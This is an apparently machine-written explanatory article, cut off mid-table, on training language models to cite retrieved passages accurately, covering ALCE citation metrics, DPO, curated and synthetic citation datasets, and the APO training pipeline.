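# Training language models to cite accurately with curated and synthetic preference data

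## What accurate citation means, and how a model learns from preferences

A language model writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Many products built on these models first search for documents relevant to a user's question, add them to the model's input, and have the model answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and Bing Chat and Perplexity were early examples. The model also marks which document supports each sentence so that readers can check the answer.

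Language models' citations are often wrong. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on open-ended questions and found that about half of their answers were not fully supported by the passages they cited. Both models are long out of date, but researchers have kept working on the remedy, which is to train the model further on examples of good citation. Usually, the model first imitates a small set of well-cited answers. It then learns from a much larger, machine-made set of paired answers, in which one answer cites better than the other, so the results depend on how "better" is defined.

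### The task

The model receives a question and a numbered list of passages. It returns an answer in which each statement is followed by the numbers, in square brackets, of the passages that support it. Gao and colleagues set the details of this format for their benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), and later work on training has largely kept them. Each passage is 100 words long, because short extracts are easier for people to verify than whole web pages and more of them fit into the model's input. Each statement is one sentence, so the answer is a sequence $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and each $s_i$ has a list of cited passages $C_i$, at most three in practice. ALCE treats every sentence as needing a citation, even pleasantries like "I'm happy to help" that don't need one, but such sentences turned out to be rare.

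A search engine supplies the passages, and many of them are useless. On one of ALCE's question sets, the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the required answers. To answer completely, the model would have to supply the rest from memory, with no passage to cite.

Without documents to hand, a model has to reconstruct titles and authors from what it absorbed in training, and the work it names may not exist. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and invented titles, but that such inventions are relatively easy to spot. When a model cites from a numbered list of documents instead, every citation points to a real text unless the model prints a number beyond the end of the list. The model can still cite a real passage that does not support its sentence, and that error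 is harder to notice.

Another approach is to let the model answer from memory, then have a program attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. Gao and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT. The answers were nearly as correct as before, but the share of fully supported statements dropped from 73.6% to 26.7% because the model's sentences, though often true, did not resemble anything in the retrieved text.

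### Supported and faithful citations

A citation is *supported* if its passage backs the statement it is attached to, and *faithful* if the model relied on that passage when it produced the statement. A citation can have one property without the other. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks for the capital of Germany, passage 1 says that it is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin", citing passage 1. The citation is supported, but a model hardly needs a passage to answer this question. If it produced "Berlin" from memory and then picked a passage that agreed, the citation is not faithful, and Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalised. The printed answer is the same whether or not the model relied on the passage, so tests of faithfulness have to examine how the model produced it.

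A second passage in their example praises Berlin's night-life. If a model cites it only because it contains the word "Berlin", the model has post-rationalised and the citation is also wrong. The opposite mismatch occurs when a model draws on a passage and cites it, but writes something the passage does not contain.

Wallat and colleagues' formal definition requires a faithful citation to be supported as well. For training, it is clearer to treat support and faithfulness separately, because they serve different needs. A reader who wants to verify a sentence needs support, and can ignore where the model got the sentence. Faithfulness matters when checking is hard, as with long legal or medical documents, because the reader is then trusting that the answer came from the source. A training signal that measures only support does not guarantee faithfulness.

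### How ALCE scores citations

ALCE's rules for measuring support use an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis). Its output, $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$, is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

A statement has a *citation recall* of 1 if it carries at least one citation and its cited passages, joined into a single text, entail it:

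$$C_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1.$$

Otherwise its recall is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.

*Citation precision* applies to each citation separately. A citation $c_{i,j}$ counts as irrelevant if and only if both of these hold:

$$\phi(c_{i,j}, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}), s_i) = 1.$$

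A citation is irrelevant if the cited passage cannot support the statement by itself and the other cited passages support the statement without it. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average score of all its citations.

If a statement lacks support, every citation on it scores 0. A redundant citation doesn't lower the score as long as its passage would support the statement alone. Gao and colleagues allowed this because people often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice. But a passage that supports only part of a statement can be wrongly counted as irrelevant, which is one of several weaknesses of automatic scoring.

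The entailment model, called TRUE, is a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on six public datasets of text pairs. It is named after a 2022 study by Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues. *TRUE* compared 12 automatic consistency checks on 11 human-labelled datasets and found large entailment models among the strongest. Despite its name, the model checks only whether a text agrees with its source, which is how the study defines consistency, so a false sentence that repeats a false passage counts as consistent.

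Later papers usually combine recall $R$ and precision $P$ into their harmonic mean, citation F1. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) write it as $2PR/(P+R)$ in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A user asks what happened to the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Passage 1 gives the date it opened, passage 2 the date it collapsed, passage 3 the wind speed at the time, and passage 4 a description of its narrow deck. The model answers in four statements.

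| Statement | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened on 1 July 1940. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It stood for about four months. | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| It fell in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. | 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| A replacement opened in 1950. | none | 0 | – |

Three of the four statements have support, so recall is 0.75. Four of the five citations count, so precision is 0.80, and F1 is about 0.77. Neither date alone shows that the bridge stood for four months, but removing either leaves the statement unsupported, so both citations count. The citation to passage 4 doesn't count because that passage gives no wind speed and passage 3 supports the statement without it.

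If the model ignores the cap of three and attaches all four passages to every statement, recall stays at 0.75, since no passage mentions the replacement. Only the same four of the 16 citations count, so precision falls to 0.25 and F1 to 0.375. Even if passage 4 had mentioned the replacement, raising recall to 1, precision would be 5/16 and F1 about 0.48. Scoring on recall alone would reward citing everything, but including precision penalizes the extra citations.

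Copying a source is a more effective way to game citation scores. Gao and colleagues submitted the top retrieved passage as the answer, with a citation to that passage, and got 99.4% on both citation recall and precision. Its fluency score, which compares the text with human writing, was only 20.8, against 66.6 for ChatGPT. Copying just the passage's first two sentences kept fluency at 67.2 and citation scores near 99%, but these answers contained only 18.9% of the required facts, against 40.4% for ChatGPT. A citation score is therefore of little use without a measure of answer quality.

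How one measures that depends on the test set. Three recur in the training literature:

- ASQA, from Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, has ambiguous factual questions such as who ruled France in 1830, when there were two rulers. The score is the share of the reference short answers that appear word for word in the model's answer.
- ELI5, from Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, has "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". An OpenAI model extracts three claims from a human answer, and the score is the share of them that the model's answer entails, again according to TRUE.
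- StrategyQA, from Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, has yes/no questions whose reasoning steps the reader must work out, like the one in that title. The score is plain accuracy.

ASQA and ELI5 are two of the three datasets in ALCE. The third, made up of questions whose answers are lists, appears less often in training papers. Later researchers added StrategyQA, applying ALCE's citation rules to it. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found nine studies that had reused ALCE as a benchmark, and only one other benchmark that had been reused.

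### Learning by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach a model to cite. Developers collect questions, passages and well-cited answers, then adjust the model to make those answers more probable. For an input $x$ and an example answer $y$, training minimizes the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters.

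This loss uses only the good answer. If the example cites passage 3 for the wind speed, training raises the probability of a "3" at that point and, since probabilities sum to one, slightly lowers the probability of the alternatives. But no example marks a citation to passage 4 as a mistake. The loss also doesn't give citations extra weight. Human answers in ASQA average 65 words, so a few passage numbers are a small part of what the model learns to reproduce.

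Imitation can improve citations considerably, even though its signal about errors is indirect. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that it teaches mainly the surface form of citing, such as where the brackets go, is therefore probably too strong. In *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) took a 2023 model, Llama-2-13B, that had already learned the citation format. They compared further training by imitating the better statement of each pair with training on the whole pair. On ASQA, imitation lowered citation F1 from 63.5 to 61.4, while training on the pairs raised it to 71.2. On ELI5, imitation did better, raising citation F1 from 18.2 to 32.5, compared with 25.2 for the pairs.

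### Learning from pairs

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same input, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the bridge example, both answers might say that the bridge fell in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, but the chosen answer cites passage 3 and the rejected one wrongly cites passage 4, so the training data includes an example of the citation mistake.

The older way to use such pairs has two stages. One trains a separate reward model to score answers so that chosen ones come out higher, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a standard assumption about preferences: the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)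 - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

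$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains involves only the language model and its starting point. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, $\log\,[\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,]$. The DPO loss is then

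$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\, \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\,]\big).$$

The other symbols are:

- $x$ is the input, here the question with its numbered passages.
- $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and the rejected answer ("w" for winner, "l" for loser).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$.
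- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the squeezing function above, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ compares the probability of a single answer $y$ under the new model with its probability under the old one. It is positive if the answer has become more probable and negative if it has become less so. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios.

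At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss has fallen to $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of about 0.08, so moving further from the reference could reduce the loss only slightly.

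Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight. Each pair's gradient is scaled in proportion to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start of training, about 0.38 in the example, and close to 1 for a pair with a large negative margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5, even though the chosen answer has become less probable than it was before DPO training. DPO raises chosen answers relative to rejected ones but does not guarantee that they become more probable. The subtraction is useful for citations. If two answers are identical up to a passage number, the text before that number contributes equally to both log-ratios and cancels out, so the model learns from the pair which passage to cite, not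 how to word the text before it.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as far simpler to implement and more stable to train than the two-stage approach. The method still needs the imitation stage, which normally supplies the reference model, so the usual recipe starts with a small curated set and then moves to preference pairs.

### Why data is the bottleneck

The DPO formula has no term for citations, so the model learns whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. If the chosen answers also happen to be longer, it can learn to write longer answers. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build such data, Song (2026) argues that the construction of the data, rather than the training algorithm by itself, determines the direction and quality of the result.

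Good citation data is slow to make by hand because annotators have to read the source to judge a citation. For an answer of four statements with three passages behind each, that means reading up to 1,200 words of source text, and a pair of answers can double that. Annotators also need training. To collect ASQA's answers, Stelmakh and colleagues put 27 people through a self-study session, a live video session and a five-question exam that the researchers marked by hand. This produced answers to 6,316 questions, but without a citation for each statement. Gao and colleagues could not provide training data with ALCE because the datasets they drew on had no examples of citing to learn from.

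Li and colleagues gathered 6,330 curated examples from existing collections and then, citing the cost of human labels, generated 95,263 preference pairs by machine. Labelling that many pairs by hand would take nearly 1,600 hours at an optimistic one minute each, and would cost about 32,000 dollars at the 20 dollars an hour that Gao and colleagues paid their annotators. A large company could afford that once, but standard DPO uses answers sampled from the reference model, so a new model requires new answers and new labels. Developers have increasingly used other language models as judges instead, which Song attributes to the cost and variability of human judgments. These models have biases of their own, including a bias towards longer answers.

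## Collecting examples of well-cited answers

A model needs examples of good citations before it can learn to imitate them. Collections of well-cited answers, such as those from which Li and colleagues drew their curated set, vary widely in who wrote and checked the answers. Early collections relied on paid workers. Later ones used text that already had citations, mostly from Wikipedia, or answers written by a stronger model. Machine-written answers are far cheaper, but many contain unsupported sentences, which shifts much of the cost from writing to checking.

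### Answers that people wrote or checked

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) paid contractors to demonstrate the whole task for OpenAI's GPT-3. The contractors searched with a simplified web browser, saved extracts from pages as references, and wrote an answer from them. They produced 6,209 demonstrations at about 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours in total. Contractors also compared 21,548 pairs of model answers at about 10 minutes each, which took another 3,600 hours. Even with that much time per comparison, two contractors agreed on the better answer only 73% of the time.

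The comparisons improved the answers. Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on them and used it to pick the best of 64 answers from the model that had imitated the demonstrations. People preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, while imitation alone would not normally exceed 50%. However, this preference rate measures overall usefulness, of which citation quality was only one part.

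In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) avoided the cost of collecting demonstrations by showing DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher a few examples and having it write tens of thousands of answers, each with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Raters then judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation fully supported it. An answer could pass one test and fail the other. For example, when asked for the most famous building in Rennes, the system named the cathedral and quoted a page describing it as a Roman Catholic church and a historic monument. The answer was plausible but not supported, because the quotation doesn't show that the cathedral is famous.

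Menick and colleagues trained a system called GopherCite to imitate the about 5,000 answers that passed both tests. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs and used it for reinforcement learning and for choosing among answers. They repeated the cycle, using the improved models to produce new answers to rate. Only 24 of the first 100 candidate raters agreed with the researchers often enough to stay.

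On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported. This version was trained by imitation and chose the best of 64 answers; the same model's first answer passed 50% of the time. On 121 ELI5 questions, the best version, which also used reinforcement learning, scored 67%, against 36% for imitation alone. Declining to answer the least certain third of questions raised the scores to about 90% on the Google questions and 80% on ELI5. Menick and colleagues said they trained for support and did not try to ensure faithfulness.

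Later collections kept GopherCite's division of labour, in which a model writes and people check. For *HAGRID*, Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues (2023) took search questions for which people had already identified the relevant Wikipedia passages, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer them with citations. Four trained annotators judged the answers sentence by sentence, working about 1,400 hours at 15.20 dollars an hour, or about 21,000 dollars in total. Checking whether the citations supported an answer took three to five times as long as checking whether it was informative, and the budget ran out. The annotators checked support for only 754 of the 3,214 training answers, of which 547 (73%) were fully supported. Including the development set, which researchers use for testing, the project yielded 1,373 fully supported answers at about 15 dollars each. If the same rate holds across the training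 set, a developer who uses all 3,214 answers would train the model on nearly 900 that contain an unsupported sentence.

HAGRID has two less obvious faults. First, GPT-3.5 received only relevant passages, so the examples don't train a model to ignore irrelevant ones. Second, when a question came with more than five passages, GPT-3.5 cited the first three much more often than the rest, and a model trained on its answers may learn to favour low-numbered passages.

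Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertQA*, recruited 484 people with training and work experience in 32 fields. Each wrote questions from their own work and then judged the answers, which came from six systems. For every sentence, the expert recorded whether it was true, whether it needed a citation, and whether the source was reliable and supported it. The expert then edited the answer until its claims were correct and its sources supported them. This produced 2,177 corrected answers, which are better for a model to imitate than answers marked only pass or fail.

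The experts' labels also show what goes wrong before correction. Systems that searched before writing gave no citation for 18% of the sentences that needed one. When GPT-4 cited web addresses from memory, the sites were plausible, but the pages usually had nothing to do with the claim. About half of the medical claims had sources that experts did not consider fully reliable, and checking only whether a source supports its claim would miss this problem. Only one expert judged each answer, so some of these labels reflect one person's opinion.

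Commercial products were no better as a source of examples. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 annotators grade four products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, on 1,450 queries. The annotators skipped sentences that made no claim about the outside world. For each remaining sentence, they judged whether the cited pages together fully supported it, and whether each citation gave full, partial or no support. Only 51.5% of sentences had full support, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96), probably because some products copied their sources closely, which made citations accurate but answers less relevant. Picking training examples by usefulness alone will therefore tend to select badly cited ones.

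### Citations from Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors have already cited sources for a large amount of text. Cao and Wang (2024), in *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, turned 10,000 Wikipedia paragraphs into a dataset called SCIFI. They kept paragraphs with at least three citations, sampled from the quarter with the most citations per sentence, downloaded the cited web pages, and had GPT-4 write a question for each paragraph. Editors often cite mid-sentence, so the examples show which part of a sentence each source supports. Each paragraph's sources are mixed with five it does not cite, which avoids HAGRID's problem of showing only relevant text.

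Cao and Wang fine-tuned two 2023 models, Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-7B, on 4,000 of these examples. Both began to cite much more often, adding about 0.8 citations per sentence. Citation accuracy, scored by whether the sources entailed the claims, rose by 8 to 14 points for Llama-2-13B, depending on how the sources were shortened to fit, but barely changed for Vicuna-7B. Both models' answers also covered fewer of the facts in the original paragraphs.

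Shortening the web pages may be part of the problem. Whole pages were too long for these models, so they saw either the opening of each page or a summary. If the sentence that supports a claim was cut, the model learns from that example to cite a page without seeing the evidence. In a separate test without fine-tuning, GPT-4's citation score was 40 with truncated pages, 47 with summaries, and 59 when it could read selected pages more fully.

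SCIFI still works as a starting point. *Evaluating Design Choices in Verifiable Generation with Open-source Models* (Cao and Wang, 2025) first trained four newer models on SCIFI's 4,000 examples. Training on preference pairs then improved the models more than further imitation training did.

### Answers from a stronger model

Distillation, training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, removes most of the human labour. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares two examples of it. For SynSciQA, a language model writes cited answers and fixed rules discard the poor ones. The dataset was built from a pool of 240,670 instructions and comes in three versions of increasing quality. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on each version, its average citation F1 on the three ALCE datasets was 19.7, 25.6 and 32.8. Cleaner data clearly helped, but even the cleanest version left the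 model slightly below the 35.3 it scored without fine-tuning, when it was only prompted to cite.

FRONT trains with DPO on pairs of answers from two models, with a GPT model's cited answer as the chosen one and a weaker model's answer as the rejected one. This requires no human labeling, and FRONT's average citation F1 was 50.3. But the two models' answers also differ in length, style and much else, so the pairs don't isolate citation quality. The stronger model's answer is also not always well cited. HAGRID reports a 27% failure rate for GPT-3.5.

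An entailment model can filter distilled answers, but it discards many good ones. Malaviya and colleagues compared labels from the entailment model TRUE with their experts' labels. When TRUE accepted a claim, experts agreed 88% of the time, but it accepted only 38% of the claims that experts considered supported. It often rejected claims that combined several sources or required a little background knowledge, such as that calcium carbonate is an alkali. Filtering this way keeps the data fairly clean but biases it towards simple paraphrases. Fine-tuning TRUE on some of the experts' labels raised the share of supported claims it accepted to 91%, while its accuracy on accepted claims fell to 82%. A modest number of human labels may therefore be more useful for training the filter than as examples to imitate.

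| Collection | Who wrote the answers | Size | Main cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues | Contractors | 6,209 demonstrations | About 1,550 hours of writing | Common knowledge can go uncited |
| GopherCite, Menick and colleagues | Gopher | About 5,000 | Rating tens of thousands of answers | The quoted source may itself be wrong |
| HAGRID, Kamalloo and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 547 supported training answers | About 1,400 hours of checking | No irrelevant passages |
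| ExpertQA, Malaviya and colleagues | Six systems, corrected by experts | 2,177 | Experts' time | One judge per answer |
| SCIFI, Cao and Wang | Wikipedia editors | 9,000 for training, 4,000 used | Downloading and processing | Evidence lost when pages are shortened |
| SynSciQA, Yu and colleagues | A language model | Drawn from 240,670 instructions | Computing | Worse citations than prompting alone |
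| FRONT, Yu and colleagues | A GPT model and a weaker model | – | Computing | Pairs differ in more than citations |

### How much text a citation should cover

Dataset builders must also decide whether a citation points to a document, a passage or a single sentence. Short units are quicker to check, which is why Menick and colleagues asked for quotations instead of links. But a sentence often depends on the ones around it. If one sentence names a medieval count and the next says whose son he was, neither sentence alone supports a statement about who the count's father was.

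In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. They gave each model a complete document and a question, 585 questions in all. They split the document into numbered chunks and varied only the chunk length, which was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Another language model judged the citations, and its judgments exactly matched those of human annotators on 81% of a sample of 200 statements. Because citing a longer chunk brings in more text, Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences.

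Citation F1 was lowest for chunks of one or two sentences and usually peaked at four to eight. Moving from the smallest chunks to the best size raised citation F1 by between 2% and 97%, with a median of 40%. Answer correctness hardly changed, by between −2.3% and +4.4%. The best size depended on the task. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was four sentences for questions that combine scattered facts and 16 for summaries of government reports.

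The largest gains are probably overstated. Among Llama-3.3-70B's statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, F1 was 0.372 with one-sentence chunks and 0.667 with eight-sentence chunks. But the model can cite that much text with a single eight-sentence chunk, whereas it needs at least eight one-sentence chunks. Statements for which it lists that many separate sentences are likely to be hard, or ones it is unsure about. In a fairer test, Wang and colleagues chose the best chunk size for each dataset using half of the questions, then applied it to the other half. F1 rose by 23% on average over one-sentence chunks.

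Lenient scoring raises even that figure, because a chunk counts as relevant if any part of it is relevant, which makes longer chunks more likely to pass. Wang and colleagues reply that leniency can't explain the whole pattern, since recall, which they judge on all the cited text together, falls at the largest chunk sizes. The drop in recall explains why very long chunks do worse, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from sentences to paragraphs is real.

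A short paragraph is a sensible default unit of citation for training data, and ALCE's 100-word passages are already about that size. Wang and colleagues only prompted their models, so training on well-made sentence-level examples might still close the gap. They also didn't measure how long people take to check each kind of citation, though faster checking was the reason for preferring short ones.

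### Whether better data is enough

Yu and colleagues think work on citation has focused too much on data. To an ordinary model, the marker for passage 3 is the same few characters whatever the passage contains, and its meaning changes with every question. The model has to infer the link between marker and passage from the surrounding text, and Yu and colleagues argue that this link is too weak for cleaner examples to fix.

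Their method, C2-Cite, builds the passage's content into the marker. Inside a language model, each piece of text is represented by a list of numbers, a vector. C2-Cite replaces the usual vector for marker $i$ with $\mathbf{c}_i$, the average of the vectors of all the pieces of text in passage $i$. As the model writes, a small classifier decides at each step whether a word or a citation should come next. If it is a citation, the model's internal state $\mathbf{h}_t$ determines the probability of each passage:

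$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{z}_t), \qquad \mathbf{z}_t = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{b}.$$

$\mathbf{C}$ stacks the passage vectors, $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are learned, and softmax turns the similarity scores into probabilities. The model picks a passage by its content and cannot cite a number that isn't on the list. Training adds three terms to the usual imitation loss: one for choosing the right passage, one for citing at the right moment, and one for increasing attention from later words to earlier citations.

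Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the same SynSciQA data with and without these changes. The figures are average citation F1 on ALCE:

| Training data | Ordinary imitation | C2-Cite |
|---|---|---|
| SynSciQA | 19.7 | 44.8 |
| SynSciQA+ | 25.6 | 46.6 |
| SynSciQA++ | 32.8 | 53.2 |

With the same data, the new treatment of markers added 20 to 25 points. Most of that gain seems to come from the passage vectors. Without them, the best version's F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 48.8, close to the 47.1 of ordinary imitation.

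This is good evidence that the treatment of markers can matter, but weak evidence that data can't solve the problem. FRONT didn't change how markers are treated, and reached 50.3 with different data and DPO. Yu and colleagues report a 5.8% advantage over FRONT, but that figure is relative and amounts to 2.9 points. A prompting method that first extracts key snippets from the passages scored 48.5 with no training, so SynSciQA was a weak baseline. Better data also improved C2-Cite itself, by 8.4 points from the worst version to the best. The obvious next experiment would be to train C2-Cite on FRONT's pairs. Larger models would also be worth testing, since they may already connect a citation number to its passage well enough.

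C2-Cite has a clearer advantage over FRONT in answer correctness, where it averaged 24.3 against FRONT's 20.7. The untrained model with a plain prompt averaged 22.1, so FRONT improved citations but made answers somewhat less correct.

### Faults to remove before training

Wherever they come from, examples need their mechanical faults fixed before anyone judges whether the citations are right. A short program can easily find most of these faults.

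- **Empty references.** Remove empty brackets, and passages that are blank or contain only an error message from a failed download. Web pages also change: Menick and colleagues discarded a page if its text no longer matched the extract in the search results.
- **Duplicate passages.** If passages 2 and 5 are identical and the example cites 2, imitation lowers the probability of citing 5, which would have been just as good. In a preference pair, the same accident can mark a correct citation as a mistake. Merge the copies and renumber the citations.
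- **Citations to nothing.** Reject any number beyond the end of the passage list. Then check that the evidence survived any shortening of the source, as Menick and colleagues did by making sure that the quoted text was still in the model's input.
- **Inconsistent formats.** Choose one style for multiple citations and one position relative to the full stop, and convert or drop everything else. Kamalloo and colleagues filtered out answers in the wrong format automatically. Also strip the source's own footnote numbers, which look just like citations: one of GopherCite's quotations from Wikipedia still contains one. When combining collections, check that they agree on what needs a citation. WebGPT's contractors accepted common knowledge without a source, whereas Liu and colleagues wanted one even for the statement that the Pope is Catholic.

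## A complete pipeline step by step: Automatic Preference Optimization

Automatic Preference Optimization (APO) trains a model on curated data, then on preference pairs that need no new human labels. Li and colleagues published it in 2024 and used it to train Llama-2-13B, so its scores are now outdated. But they also published the prompts, the data counts and both algorithms, so readers can follow the whole process and see where it goes wrong. They claim to be the first to apply preference learning to citation. GopherCite had already learned from preference pairs in 2022, but people rated those pairs, whereas models wrote and labelled all of APO's.

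### The curated stage

For the first stage, Li and colleagues took 6,330 examples from three existing collections: 3,508 from Liu and colleagues' audit of search products, 906 from ExpertQA and 1,916 from HAGRID.

Their cleaning rules were mostly mechanical. They removed ExpertQA examples that cited an empty reference or contained the same text under two passage numbers, and audit examples that had no source documents or cited a source recorded as "None". They then converted the support labels and citation format to a single standard.

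None of the listed rules removes an unsupported sentence. In the audit, annotators found full support for only about half of the sentences. HAGRID's annotators confirmed 547 training answers as fully supported, so at least 754 of the 1,301 that APO took from HAGRID's training set were unchecked or had failed the check. The audited answers averaged 4.3 statements but only 3.2 citations, so many statements had no citation, even though the instruction in each training input was to cite one to three documents in every sentence.

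Training made two passes over these examples. The resulting model then wrote all the data for the second stage.

### Labelling the model's answers

The second stage starts from 27,103 questions and instructions in seven public collections. These include 2,333 questions from ASQA's training set, but most are general requests of the kind people make to a chatbot. For each one, the first algorithm does the following:

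1. It searches Wikipedia and keeps the top five passages.
2. A critic labels each passage as relevant or irrelevant to the question.
3. The first-stage model answers from the passages, with citations.
4. The critic judges whether each cited passage supports its statement.

The critic comes from *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which trained a system to judge its own text as it writes. *Self-RAG* defines a passage as relevant if it provides useful information for the task, and grades support as full, partial or none. GPT-4 produced the training labels, judging 19,317 examples for relevance and 11,181 for support. The researchers checked 20 of each by hand and agreed with 19 of the relevance labels and 18 of the support labels. A critic based on Llama-2-7B, trained to reproduce GPT-4's labels, matched 93.5% of them for support but only 80.2% for relevance.

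APO's labels may be less accurate than that. Li and colleagues name selfrag_llama2_7b as their critic, but it appears to be Self-RAG's answer-writing model, which learned its labels from Self-RAG's critic. If so, APO's labels are two steps removed from GPT-4's.

The critic also judges each cited passage separately. In the bridge example, neither passage alone fully supports the statement that the bridge stood for about four months. APO reduces the three levels of support to yes or no, and Li and colleagues don't explain which one partial support becomes. If it counts as no, APO will treat some correct combinations of sources as failures.

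### Writing good and bad sentences

The second algorithm splits the labelled answers into statements. For each statement, the first-stage model writes alternative versions, given the question and the preceding sentences.

1. Keep the statement only if the critic judged all its cited passages relevant.
2. Retrieve the top 100 passages for the question and select ten that the critic considers irrelevant. If it considers them all relevant, use the last ten.
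3. If the cited passages support the statement, add any others from the original five that also support it. From this enlarged set, write one good sentence and one containing a deliberate error. Write a second bad sentence from the irrelevant passages. This gives two pairs with the same chosen sentence.
4. If the cited passages don't support the statement, write one good sentence, and write one bad sentence from the other retrieved passages. This gives one pair.

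Adding the other supporting passages in step 3 keeps the chosen sentence from omitting an equally good source. Step 4 is harder to reproduce because, in the published pseudo-code, its good sentence uses an enlarged set of passages that only step 3 defines.

The writer model is given the passages before it writes the sentence, so a chosen sentence probably draws on the text it cites. This is the reverse of post-rationalisation. However, the model can still write from memory, and Li and colleagues did not test whether it did.

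More seriously, the algorithm never checks the new sentences. It assumes that the model followed its prompt, so that each chosen sentence is supported and each rejected sentence contains an error. But the model still made many citation errors, and part of its prompt was confusing. The prompt included instructions to use facts from the evidence, but also "Don't use any evidence that can be directly retrieved from the evidences", perhaps to discourage copying. Running the critic on the finished sentences would have been an easy way to remove some of the bad pairs.

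### Four kinds of error

A good sentence is both relevant and supported. Li and colleagues define one kind of error that makes a sentence irrelevant and three that they class as failures of support. They left out sentences that are both irrelevant and unsupported because these are easy to reject. In DPO, a pair's gradient shrinks as the model ranks it correctly by a wider margin, so easy pairs soon contribute little to training.

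The bridge question illustrates all four. Suppose the chosen sentence is "The bridge opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November", citing passages 1 and 2.

| Error type | Rejected sentence | Passages cited | Fault |
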